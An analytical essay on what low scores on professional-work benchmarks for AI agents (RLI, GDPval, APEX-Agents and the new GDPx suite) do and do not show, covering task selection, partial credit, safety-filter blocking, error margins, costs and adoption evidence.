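When these test suites launched, their developers mostly took low scores as evidence that agents weren't ready to do professional work alone. Mazeika and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that AI systems were "far from capable of autonomously performing the diverse demands of remote labor". Vidgen and colleagues drew a milder conclusion from APEX-Agents, that agents can do complex professional work but often do it inconsistently. Sun and colleagues chose the name Agents' Last Exam partly because passing would show that an agent was ready for sustained work in a profession. Failing doesn't prove that an agent can't do useful work, just as someone who fails a bar exam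 may still be a useful legal assistant.

By July 2026, the Center for AI Safety was treating RLI's low scores as an early stage of rapid progress. It agreed that agents fell short of professional quality on most projects, but stressed that the best automation rate had risen from 2.5% to 15.8% in under a year. It said this trend "directly captures how quickly the automation of remote work is advancing".

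Brand and Burnham of Epoch AI think we can't tell from these scores how much of a job AI can do, because the tasks, unlike jobs, are self-contained. They expect AI to become more useful as scores rise. But they argue that even AI with very high scores on RLI, GDPval and APEX-Agents would not automate whole professions, and that workers would instead delegate more and spend more time planning and checking, as programmers already do. Their argument is about high scores, but it also limits what we can conclude from a low score.

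The launch papers and the Center don't contradict each other, because an agent can fail at most professional work today and still be improving fast. Both assume that the tasks resemble the work, an assumption Brand and Burnham question.

### How the tasks differ from jobs

In all three suites that Brand and Burnham reviewed, the agent gets one prompt, works alone and hands in its files. Under APEX-Agents' instructions, agents can't ask for help or clarification, and RLI leaves out projects that require human interaction. This can make a task harder than the real job. An agent unsure which of two layouts a client would prefer has to guess, and no colleague will catch an early mistake before it affects later work. RLI's comparison with freelancers may also be uneven, because some of them may have revised their work after client feedback. The critic in the July setup could point out faults,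 but it had no information about the client's wishes beyond the brief.

In other ways, the tasks are easier than real work. Someone has already decided what needs doing and collected the material. GDPval and RLI supply only the relevant files, while APEX-Agents adds irrelevant duplicates and half-finished projects. None of the three requires an agent to follow a company's wider policies or strategy. Removing confidential details may also have simplified the data. Brand and Burnham found that about 5% of GDPval's tasks are set at a time that has since passed. One asks for an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, and an agent with web access can now look up what happened.

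Nobody has measured whether these differences raise or lower scores overall, and the effect probably varies by job. RLI's tidy briefs are fairly realistic for freelancers, whose projects come with little context, but less so for an analyst inside a company, who has to know its systems, people and history.

The suites also leave out much of the working week. Before building APEX-Agents, Vidgen and colleagues surveyed 227 bankers, consultants and lawyers, who reported spending 47% of their time on the core activities of their jobs. The rest went on meetings, messages, administration, learning and unproductive time. Lawyers reported spending 50% of their time on core activities, and 56% of that on research, documents and contracts. An agent that could do all of this research and drafting would take over about 28% of a lawyer's week. Its score on such tasks doesn't directly measure how well it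 could do the other 72%.

### Work that people judge by eye or ear

RLI leans towards visual and audio work because people judge its deliverables by eye or ear. Brand and Burnham attribute models' low scores on it partly to the fact that models are generally weaker at such work than at text.

How well a score applies elsewhere depends on how similar the mix of work is. Suppose an agent can do 10% of visual projects and 60% of written ones. It would score 20% on a suite where four fifths of the projects are visual, but it could do 50% of the projects in an office where four fifths are written.

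RLI's low launch score was therefore good evidence about AI's ability to do the work of animation studios, but weak evidence about its ability to do the work of insurers or law firms. But RLI's emphasis on visual work can't explain low scores in general, because launch scores on APEX-Agents were also low and most of its tasks need only a written reply.

The slant also weakens the Center's claim that RLI's trend directly captures the automation of remote work. If better vision caused much of the rise in November 2026, remote bookkeeping may have changed far less than the score did.

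### Does a low score mark a maximum task length?

Many RLI projects are long, but that alone doesn't show that agents can handle short jobs and not ones that last several days. Time-horizon analysis relies on a similar assumption about task length. It plots a model's success rate against the time that tasks take people, and summarises the model's ability as the length of task it can complete reliably.

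The Center for AI Safety tried this on RLI, but success didn't fall as human hours rose, so it found no project length at which the models began to fail. The evidence is limited because Fable 5 passed only 38 projects. If the projects are split into four groups of 60, each group has nine or ten passes, and the 95% interval for its true rate runs from roughly 9% to 27%. With intervals that wide, the data could miss a gentle decline in success, but probably not a steep one.

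*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), also found only a weak link. Experienced workers rated AI responses to thousands of written tasks. The paper compares the results with those of METR, which evaluates AI models mostly on tasks from software engineering and research. The table applies the slope from each study to an imaginary model that succeeds on 60% of one-hour tasks.

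| Time the task takes a person | Success with MIT's slope | Success with METR's slope |
|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 66% | 82% |
| 1 hour | 60% | 60% |
| 10 hours | 53% | 34% |

RLI's pattern may be flat partly because the hours a project takes a person often reflect tedium rather than difficulty. Brand and Burnham think, judging by the public projects, that the long ones mainly involve many fiddly details. One freelancer reported spending 60 hours on a 3D model of some earbuds and five short animations of them. An agent that can make one such animation may need little extra skill to make five.

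Task length can still matter within a field. Mertens and colleagues found that success fell significantly with length in about half of their groups of occupations, including architecture and engineering, and showed no clear trend in the rest. Knowing that a project takes two hours or sixty therefore isn't enough to tell a client whether an agent with a low RLI score will complete it.

### Can a model that fails alone still help?

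A suite that grades finished deliverables tests only whether a model can do a task alone. People often confuse this with two other questions, whether the model can help a person do the task and whether using it is worthwhile. Mazeika and colleagues make a similar distinction when they describe results like GDPval's as a sign that AI could assist workers, and present RLI as a test of automating whole projects.

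Failed attempts may still contain useful work. On APEX-Agents, Gemini 3 Flash fully passed 24% of its runs, earned partial credit on 33%, scored zero on 40% and ran out of steps on the remaining 3%. Some of the zeros may also have contained usable work, because 92 of the 480 tasks have only one criterion and so can't award partial credit.

Hayati, Setiani and colleagues (2026), in *Kolab*, recorded what happens when a person stays involved. Fifty professionals from 40 occupations worked on problems from their own jobs with Claude, and some used other AI tools too. Annotators then labelled what the professionals did with 692 pieces of AI output:

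- They used 65.9% as delivered.
- They changed 19.1% before using them.
- They rejected 15.0%.

In one session, Claude produced a floor plan with dimensions. The architect kept the zoning, fixed the lobby and storage areas, and rebuilt the walls in the design program Revit. Claude's plan would probably have failed on RLI, but the architect used it as a starting point.

An agent could match these figures and still score very low when working alone. Each session had about seven labelled outputs. If each had an independent 65.9% chance of being usable as delivered, all seven would be usable in only about 5% of sessions. The same agent could then help with 85% of the steps but complete only one project in twenty without corrections. The study has no comparison group working without AI, so we can't tell from it whether the help saved time. The professionals also chose the problems and planned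 the steps, which is part of the work the agent has to do in RLI.

A randomised experiment provides stronger evidence. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) gave more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers short professional tasks to do with either no AI or one of 13 models. Those with AI finished faster, which raised their base earnings per minute by 81%, and experts gave their work higher grades. Merali also had experts grade the models' own answers on tasks that needed only analysis and writing.

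| Who did the work | Average grade out of 7 |
|---|---|
| People without AI | 3.5 |
| Weaker models alone | About 3.3 to 3.7 |
| Strongest models alone | About 5 to 6 |
| People with AI | About 4.3, whichever model they had |

Models that were no better than an unassisted person still improved people's work, but people using the strongest models produced worse work than those models did alone. A model's solo score was therefore a poor guide to the quality of assisted work, although newer models did save people more time.

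AI helped much less with tasks that required several steps in other software. It raised total earnings by $0.34 a minute on those tasks, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, compared with $1.58 on analysis and writing. Participants had only a chat window and couldn't hand the software work to an agent, so this result doesn't confirm what the agent suites found. The tasks also took only about 26 minutes on average, far less than an RLI project.

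AI can also slow people down. METR (2026) reports that in early 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. *From Task Success to Productive Success* (Imai, İnan and Alikhani, 2026) reports that the developers believed AI had made them 20% faster. In a later METR experiment that began in August 2025, developers returning from the first study took an estimated 18% less time with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 38% less time to 9% more.

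METR considers the newer figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate how much AI helps. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had kept some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to do them without AI, and AI probably helps most with those tasks.

### The MIT study of acceptable work

Mertens and colleagues measured how often a manager would accept AI's written work without changes. They started from the US government's descriptions of what people do in each occupation. Raters with relevant experience then gave over 60,000 scores, on a scale of 1 to 9, to responses from 41 models.

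| Rating | Meaning | Share of responses |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Usable as delivered, better than an average worker's | 27.0% |
| 8 | Usable as delivered, about as good as an average worker's | 22.7% |
| 7 | Usable as delivered, but only minimally sufficient | 10.3% |
| 1–6 | Needs editing or redoing | 40.0% |

The top three rows add up to the study's main result, a success rate of 60% for work that is at least minimally sufficient. A *Fortune* article about an April version of the study, *MIT created duplicate AI workers to tackle thousands of different tasks* (Bove, 2026), left out "at least" in its headline, which described AI as "still just 'minimally sufficient'" most of the time. In the July version, only about one response in ten was just minimally sufficient, and half were as good as an average worker's or better.

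The 60% is far higher than RLI's 2.5% from late 2025, but the two studies selected their tasks very differently. Mertens and colleagues kept only tasks on which GPT-4 estimated that a language model could save at least 10% of the time, which is nearly the opposite of keeping tasks that models fail. Their prompts contained all the necessary information and asked for no more than 700 words. The highest success rate, 69.0%, was for installation, maintenance and repair, where the tasks covered the written side of largely physical jobs. The study can show that models often produce acceptable text, but not that they could do 60% of anyone's job.

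Mertens and colleagues also describe progress differently, as a "rising tide" of broad and gradual improvement. On tasks that take people about 1.5 hours, the best models' success rate rose from 60% in spring 2024 to 70% in summer 2025. If progress continued at this pace, models would succeed on 88% to 97% of the tasks by 2030, still only at the minimally sufficient level. The researchers treat this range as an upper bound because growth in computing power may slow.

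RLI's scores rose much faster than the MIT success rate, even after allowing for the shape of the logistic curve. In the curve's units, the MIT success rate rose by about 0.35 a year, while RLI's best score rose by 3.3 in 13 months, more than eight times as fast. RLI's setup improved during those months, and RLI launched just after the MIT data ends, so the type of work doesn't explain all of the difference. Still, RLI's fast rise isn't a safe basis for forecasting progress on written work, where models started from a much higher level.

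### When does using AI pay?

A client can have an agent try a project first and hire a professional only if it fails. If the attempt costs *a*, checking it costs *k*, the professional charges *h* and the agent succeeds with probability *p*, the client pays an average of *a* + *k* + (1 − *p*)*h*. Trying the agent first therefore saves money on average if *p* is greater than (*a* + *k*) ÷ *h*.

If Fable 5 spends its limit of $150 on a project and checking the work costs $30, each attempt costs $180. Professionals charged an average of $633 for RLI's projects, so the agent would have to succeed 28% of the time to break even at that price. At the median price of $200, it would have to succeed 90% of the time. Fable 5's success rate of 15.8% is too low at either price. If Fable 5.2 cost the same to run, its 41.3% rate would be high enough at the average price but not at the median.

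Agents' success rate on RLI doesn't fall as projects take professionals longer, and longer projects generally cost more. Trying an agent first may therefore start to save money on long, expensive projects before it does on short ones, unless the agent's costs rise as fast as the professional's.

The calculation treats a failed deliverable as worthless, but *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) points out that firms can also automate part of a task and have workers guide or refine the result. Whether a low-scoring model saves money can therefore depend on how useful its failed deliverables are. If Fable 5 produced near misses on another 30% of projects, for example, and each saved the professional half the work, the total saving would be about 31% of the average price, slightly more than the 28% spent on attempts and checking.

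Mazeika and colleagues have their own cost measure, autoflation, which is the percentage by which the total cost of all 240 projects would fall if each client bought the cheapest acceptable deliverable, from a person or an AI. The formula leaves out the cost of failed attempts and checking, so it gives the saving for a client who knows in advance which projects the AI will pass.

Suites also don't measure the worker's own effort. Imai and colleagues estimated it from the amount of text people wrote and read while working with AI. Among travel-planning sessions with equally good results, the most laborious took about 70 times as much effort as the easiest. These sessions used older models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, but a suite that graded only the final itinerary would still miss such differences.

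### Do suite scores predict actual use?

Few studies directly compare suite scores with productivity. Merali's experiment comes close because it measured how models performed on the same tasks, both alone and with people. Most others compare estimates of AI's capabilities with records of what people use it for.

In *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026) used a language model to simulate workers using a chatbot and estimated how much time the workers would save. They predicted that in 47% of US occupations, workers would make substantial savings on at least half of their tasks. Yet in Anthropic's data, Claude was little used for 79% of the tasks with large predicted savings. Apart from limits such as the need for physical work, the main obstacles to saving more time were privacy rules and companies' internal systems.

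Those obstacles count against Sun and colleagues' claim that AI has limited economic use in many professions largely because benchmarks don't measure sustained, realistic work. A better benchmark might lead to better agents, but those agents would still need permission to read confidential files. The 79% is a rough figure, though, because the savings are simulated and many people use other companies' models.

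Somerstep, Guha and colleagues (2026), in *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability*, also found that AI capability exceeded use in nine occupations. They tested only Kimi K2.5, which also wrote the scenarios and simulated both the tools and the user. Their usage data came from public chats, many of them with much older models, so the study is weak evidence about current use.

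Companies can also make heavy use of AI agents that score low on a test. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that by November 2026, Claude was writing more than 90% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase. OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday. That month, the best published RLI result left 59% of projects without an acceptable deliverable. The companies' figures measure how much work AI does, not the value of that work, but they show that an agent can fail most projects on one suite and still do a large share of the work in another field.

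Most recorded use of AI involves a person throughout. *The AI Skills Shift* (2026) analysed 3,364 patterns of interaction from Anthropic's usage data and classed 78.7% as collaborative. In the other 21.3%, people handed over the whole task, as RLI and APEX-Agents do. People may delegate less than they could, so this split doesn't measure what models can do. But a full-pass rate leaves out collaborative work, which is more common.

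High scores don't guarantee adoption either. On Epoch AI's podcast, Tom Adamczewski said that OpenAI had meant GDPval to be an early indicator of automation, but that models' high scores on it didn't seem to match the productivity statistics. Burnham replied that nobody should have expected such self-contained tasks to predict automation. In his experience, models had become much better over the previous year at the kind of work GDPval tests, such as written reports that would take him less than a day. *Adoption Telemetry* (2026) adds that benchmarks can't detect when an agent that passes all of them still loses its users.

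*AlphaEval* (2026) surveyed 27 companies that sell AI products, and 63% had low confidence that model updates improved those products. These companies can see their own customers and data, so an outsider who has only a suite's score should be even less confident about whether a better model helps.

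## What does a careful reading of one new suite look like?

GDPx is a suite of 206 tasks in 11 fields, from chip design to law. The research company SemiAnalysis launched it at the start of November 2026, and the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 12.0%. SemiAnalysis wants GDPx to be the world's best measure of general agentic capability, but the way the company chose and graded the tasks supports a narrower reading of the 12%.

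### Who built GDPx?

SemiAnalysis offers research and industry models on subjects such as chips, memory and data centres. It also measures how well different hardware runs AI models, and its *InferenceX* lists OpenAI and Meta among the companies that trust those measurements. This gives it some reason to stay on good terms with two companies whose models it ranks. The launch results don't look like favouritism, though, since an Anthropic model came first and a Google model second.

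SemiAnalysis made the tasks with 14 data companies. If any of these companies also sell training tasks to AI developers, a low score helps them market those tasks, as it does for Mercor and Scale AI. Kan and colleagues' official site lists three partners for chip design, two for materials science and one for each of the other nine domains. In those nine, one company's idea of a fair task can shape the whole domain's score.

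### Which work does it cover?

Besides chip design, materials science and law, the domains are cybersecurity, biology, finance, quantitative trading, hardware design, software engineering, alignment (making AI systems behave as intended) and recursive self-improvement (using AI to improve AI). Kan and colleagues chose the domains because they expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from sectors where the most capable models earn back their high cost, rather than from the whole economy. They think it is a mistake to choose domains by share of GDP or from the US government's list of occupations, and they deliberately left out government, real estate and insurance.

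That is a sensible way to track the most expensive models, if the forecast is right. But it means the 12% doesn't estimate a share of GDP, despite the suite's name. Several of the domains, including alignment, recursive self-improvement and software engineering, are work that AI companies do themselves. An agent that scores 12% might be able to do most of an insurer's paperwork or hardly any of it.

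### How hard were the tasks meant to be?

Kan and colleagues write in the launch post that a reason to work with specialists is that it takes real expertise to make a finance or cybersecurity task that models like GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 "can only solve < 20% of the time." The 20% threshold may be a target for those two fields rather than a requirement for all 206 tasks.

If every task did meet the target, the target largely determined the launch score. A model that passes each task less than 20% of the time must average less than 20%, and if its chances were spread evenly between zero and 20%, it would average 10%. Opus 5.5 scored 12.0% and GPT-6 Astra 9.6%. Scores like these show that the partners succeeded in finding hard tasks, but not how common such tasks are in a chip designer's or biologist's work.

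RLI's launch score was lower, at 2.5%, but its developers hadn't selected projects by whether models failed them. That score is therefore better evidence about the work RLI sampled than GDPx's 12% is about its 11 fields.

### What does the 12% count?

The suite's launch scores can't all be plain counts of tasks passed on a single run, because ten of the 13 scores listed on the official site match no whole number of its 206 tasks. Opus 5.5's 12%, for example, falls between 24 tasks passed (11.7%) and 25 (12.1%). *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* ("The Best AI Agent Couldn't Get Past 12% in a New Test"), a launch report from the Turkish technology site Tamindir, says that even Opus 5.5 managed only 12% of the tasks, which is a natural reading of the score.

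The scores must therefore involve partial credit, repeated runs, unequal weights or a mix of these. Partial credit is likely, because Kan and colleagues write in a later post that law and finance "default to binary grading", which implies that at least some other domains don't. So the 12.0% may combine a mean score with a full-pass rate.

Nearly every model scored exactly zero in law and finance. How much those zeros lowered a model's overall score depends on how the domains are weighted. If the overall score is a plain average of the 11 domain scores, Opus 5.5's domain scores add up to 132 points (11 × 12.0). If it scored zero in both law and finance, it averaged about 14.7 in the other nine domains.

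| Assumption about Opus 5.5 | Average in the remaining domains |
|---|---|
| No domains left out | 12.0% over 11 domains |
| Zero in law and finance | 14.7% over nine domains |
| Zero in law, finance, cybersecurity, biology and alignment | 22.0% over six domains |

The last row shows a deliberately extreme case, which also assumes that Opus 5.5 earned nothing in the three domains where safety filters sometimes block a model's work. Even then, the model would have missed more than three quarters of the available credit in the other six domains. If the domains have equal weight, strict grading and safety filters can't explain most of the low score.

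The scoring rule can still change the overall score a lot. If Opus 5.5's work in law and finance deserved half marks, partial credit would have raised its overall score from 12% to 21%. Under the strict rule, a nearly correct memo or financial model gets the same score as a worthless one, and on Harvey's legal tasks most failures were near misses.

### Work that safety filters block

Some models come with safety classifiers, programs that screen requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. On GDPx, these classifiers sometimes block work in cybersecurity, biology and alignment. Kan and colleagues warn that this lowers the overall scores of models like Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, and they also publish a ranking that excludes the three domains.

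In that launch ranking, models from Anthropic and OpenAI generally hold the top places. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is the only other model close to Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, and Meta's models are well behind. On the full leaderboard, however, Meta's Muse Wonder Full came fourth with 9.0%, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 8.5%. Muse Wonder Full clearly led in cybersecurity. Gemini 4 Carbon led in biology, probably because its filters are weaker, Kan and colleagues think.

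They argue that either ranking could be called correct. A company choosing an agent for security work should count blocked tasks, because they limit the model's usefulness. But someone measuring intelligence would find it unfair to mark a model down for a task it wasn't allowed to attempt. Both points are right, but leaving out whole domains also discards the tasks that nothing blocked. A third kind of table would serve both readers better. For each of the three domains, it would show the share of tasks that a model failed and the share that a filter or refusal stopped.

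A model may itself refuse work that filters let through. By late November, Kan and colleagues had found that GPT-6.2 Astra's classifiers were weaker than its predecessor's, but that the model itself refused tasks the old classifiers had blocked. A tester who switched the classifiers off would still not see everything the model can do.

### Tools, budget and people

The leaderboard on the GDPx site lists each model's name and score but not the harness it ran in. The harness can change a score a great deal. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another. So before treating 12% as the limit of what Opus 5.5 can do, a reader needs to know which tools it had, when its runs were stopped, and whether every model worked under the same conditions.

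The site plots each model's score against its average cost per task, on a scale from $1 to $50. It leaves out Muse Wonder Full because that model has no public price. Tamindir puts Gemini 4 Carbon's cost per task at about a third of Opus 5.5's. Since their scores were only 1.1 points apart, a buyer choosing between them might reasonably care more about the price.

The leaderboard covers 20 models and no people, so readers can't compare the best agent's 12% with a human score. If specialists in each field averaged 90% under the same grading, the agent would be very far behind them. If they averaged 40%, because the criteria are strict or the briefs leave things out, its score would already be 30% of theirs.

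The site also has a section for rollouts, the step-by-step records of agents' runs. Failed runs in law and finance are the best ones to start with. A run there scores zero whether it reached a time limit, missed one criterion out of many or misunderstood the whole job, but these failures support different conclusions.

### The score three weeks later

Anthropic and OpenAI both released new flagship models in November, and by the 26th the top score had risen from 12.0% to 19.3%.

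| Model | At launch | 26 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Not yet released | 19.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Not yet released | 16.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10.9% | 10.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Not listed | 10.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% | Not given |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 8.5% | Not given |

GPT-6.2 Astra scored twice as high as GPT-6 Astra, and Fable 5.2 scored nearly twice as high as Fable 5.1. Gemini 4 Carbon's score did not change, which suggests that SemiAnalysis used the same tasks and grading on both dates. If so, the gains come from the new models and the way they were run.

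Each new version gained about 0.8 on the logistic scale, which allows for low scores rising slowly at first. Another gain of that size would raise the top score to about 35%. This is an illustration rather than a forecast, but it shows how quickly a score in this range can become out of date.

Part of the gain may come from selection, if the partners rejected tasks that GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 could do. The later scores are more informative because the partners could hardly have tuned the tasks against models that weren't out yet.

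Kan and colleagues also published a second ranking in November, but it isn't comparable with the second ranking from launch day. The launch version only removed the three domains with safety filters, while the November version also switched law and finance to partial credit, so a model could move up because of either change. GPT-6.2 Astra led both November rankings.

A model can lead overall and still be weak in one field. The November post describes GPT-6.2 Astra as bad at software engineering, where Gemini 4 Carbon had narrowly led at launch. A software company that picked its agent by overall score could choose badly.

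### Do low scores separate models better?

GDPx's difficulty is less unusual than Kan and colleagues suggest. They call it the most notable thing about the benchmark, saying that others often start with a top score above 50% and that the "massive headroom" lets GDPx distinguish between future models. But GDPval, RLI, APEX-Agents and ALE all launched with top scores below 50%, and RLI's was about a fifth of GDPx's.

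A suite needs room for scores to rise. GDPx scores clearly improved from each flagship model to its successor, which a saturated suite would not have shown. But a better model could earn all of the 80.7 points above GPT-6.2 Astra's score only if every task is sound.

Room for higher scores also doesn't help to separate models bunched near the bottom. At launch, eight of the 13 listed models scored between 6.8% and 10.9%. Mercor prints a margin of error of about five points beside each APEX-Agents score, but the GDPx list gives none. As a rough estimate, if each of the 206 tasks were a single pass or fail, a score of 12% would have a 95% margin of about 4.4 points.

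On that basis, Opus 5.5's launch score was clearly above only the bottom four of the 13 models, which scored 5.4% or less. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra was clearly ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon, but its 2.9-point lead over Fable 5.2 could easily have been chance. Kan and colleagues place both models "decisively above all other models", but the overall scores alone are not quite enough to show this for Fable 5.2. The true margins of error could be narrower, because all the models did the same tasks, and partial credit or repeated runs reduce the noise.

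The domain results are much less certain because a domain has only 19 tasks on average. A model that passed four of 19 would have a 95% interval for its pass rate from about 9% to 43%, so only a large lead deserves much weight. At launch, Kan and colleagues named Opus 5.5 the winner in quantitative trading, hardware design and chip design, and GPT-6 Astra the winner in materials science and, "convincingly", in recursive self-improvement.

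The floor effect is strongest in law and finance. Kan and colleagues switched to partial grading there in November "to get more signal", effectively conceding that harder isn't always better. Under the default rule, these tasks will separate models only when some models begin to pass.

Another evaluator's results give some support to the November ranking. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts the same two models at the top of an index that combines many tests, but ranks Fable 5.2 ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. It also places Gemini 4 Carbon one point above Opus 5.5, the reverse of their order on GDPx. The two sources agree on which models lead but disagree on the order of models with similar scores, as one would expect if GDPx measures something real with a wide margin of error.

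### Are rival suites unfair?

In the launch post, Kan and colleagues say that many popular benchmarks get around the need for expertise by including tasks that are "downright unfair". Audits of other suites have found serious faults in a large share of tasks. That supports the general complaint, but it isn't evidence that GDPx is free of such faults. Working with specialists should help but doesn't guarantee sound tasks. Experts also wrote the questions for Humanity's Last Exam, and an AI audit flagged more than a quarter of those it checked.

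GDPx's own results in law and finance deserve the same suspicion. Universal zeros could mean that the tasks are sound and extremely hard, or that each contains one requirement nobody could infer from the brief. Partial credit can't show which is true, because an agent that met 19 of 20 criteria might have missed a subtle legal issue or might have met every criterion that could be met.

The scores of zero are also based on few tasks. If the suite has 19 law tasks, a model with a true pass rate of 15% would still fail all of them about one time in twenty.

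### What the 12% supported on launch day

At launch, the score was good evidence that experts in these 11 fields could still write tasks on which the best available agents earned little credit. Safety filters and all-or-nothing grading probably didn't cause most of the shortfall. A buyer also had reason to prefer Opus 5.5 to the weakest models on the list, such as Grok 4.7 (3.9%) and GLM 5.3 (2.7%), for difficult work of this kind.

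The partners were looking for tasks that agents fail, so the 12% score didn't mean that agents could do only an eighth of the work in these fields. It also didn't establish that Opus 5.5 was better than Gemini 4 Carbon or GPT-6 Astra. Lawyers and analysts can make use of a draft that scores zero, so the result didn't show that agents were useless to them.

The most valuable addition to the leaderboard would be a human result in law and finance. If those domains are of average size, they contain about 37 tasks in total, so one fresh expert attempt at each task would be affordable. With equal domain weights, the two account for 18 of the 100 points. If experts passed most of the tasks, the models' zeros would be striking. If the experts failed too, SemiAnalysis would have good reason to check the briefs and grading before publishing version 2.

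A reader would next want the models' scores on the draft tasks that the partners rejected. If Opus 5.5 passed 70% of the drafts and the partners kept only the hardest fifth, the 12% would describe a small part of each field. If the partners rejected almost nothing, it would come much closer to describing ordinary work at the frontier. The harness and its limits matter too, but anyone with access to the tasks can test those later by rerunning the same model, while only SemiAnalysis and its partners know what they rejected.
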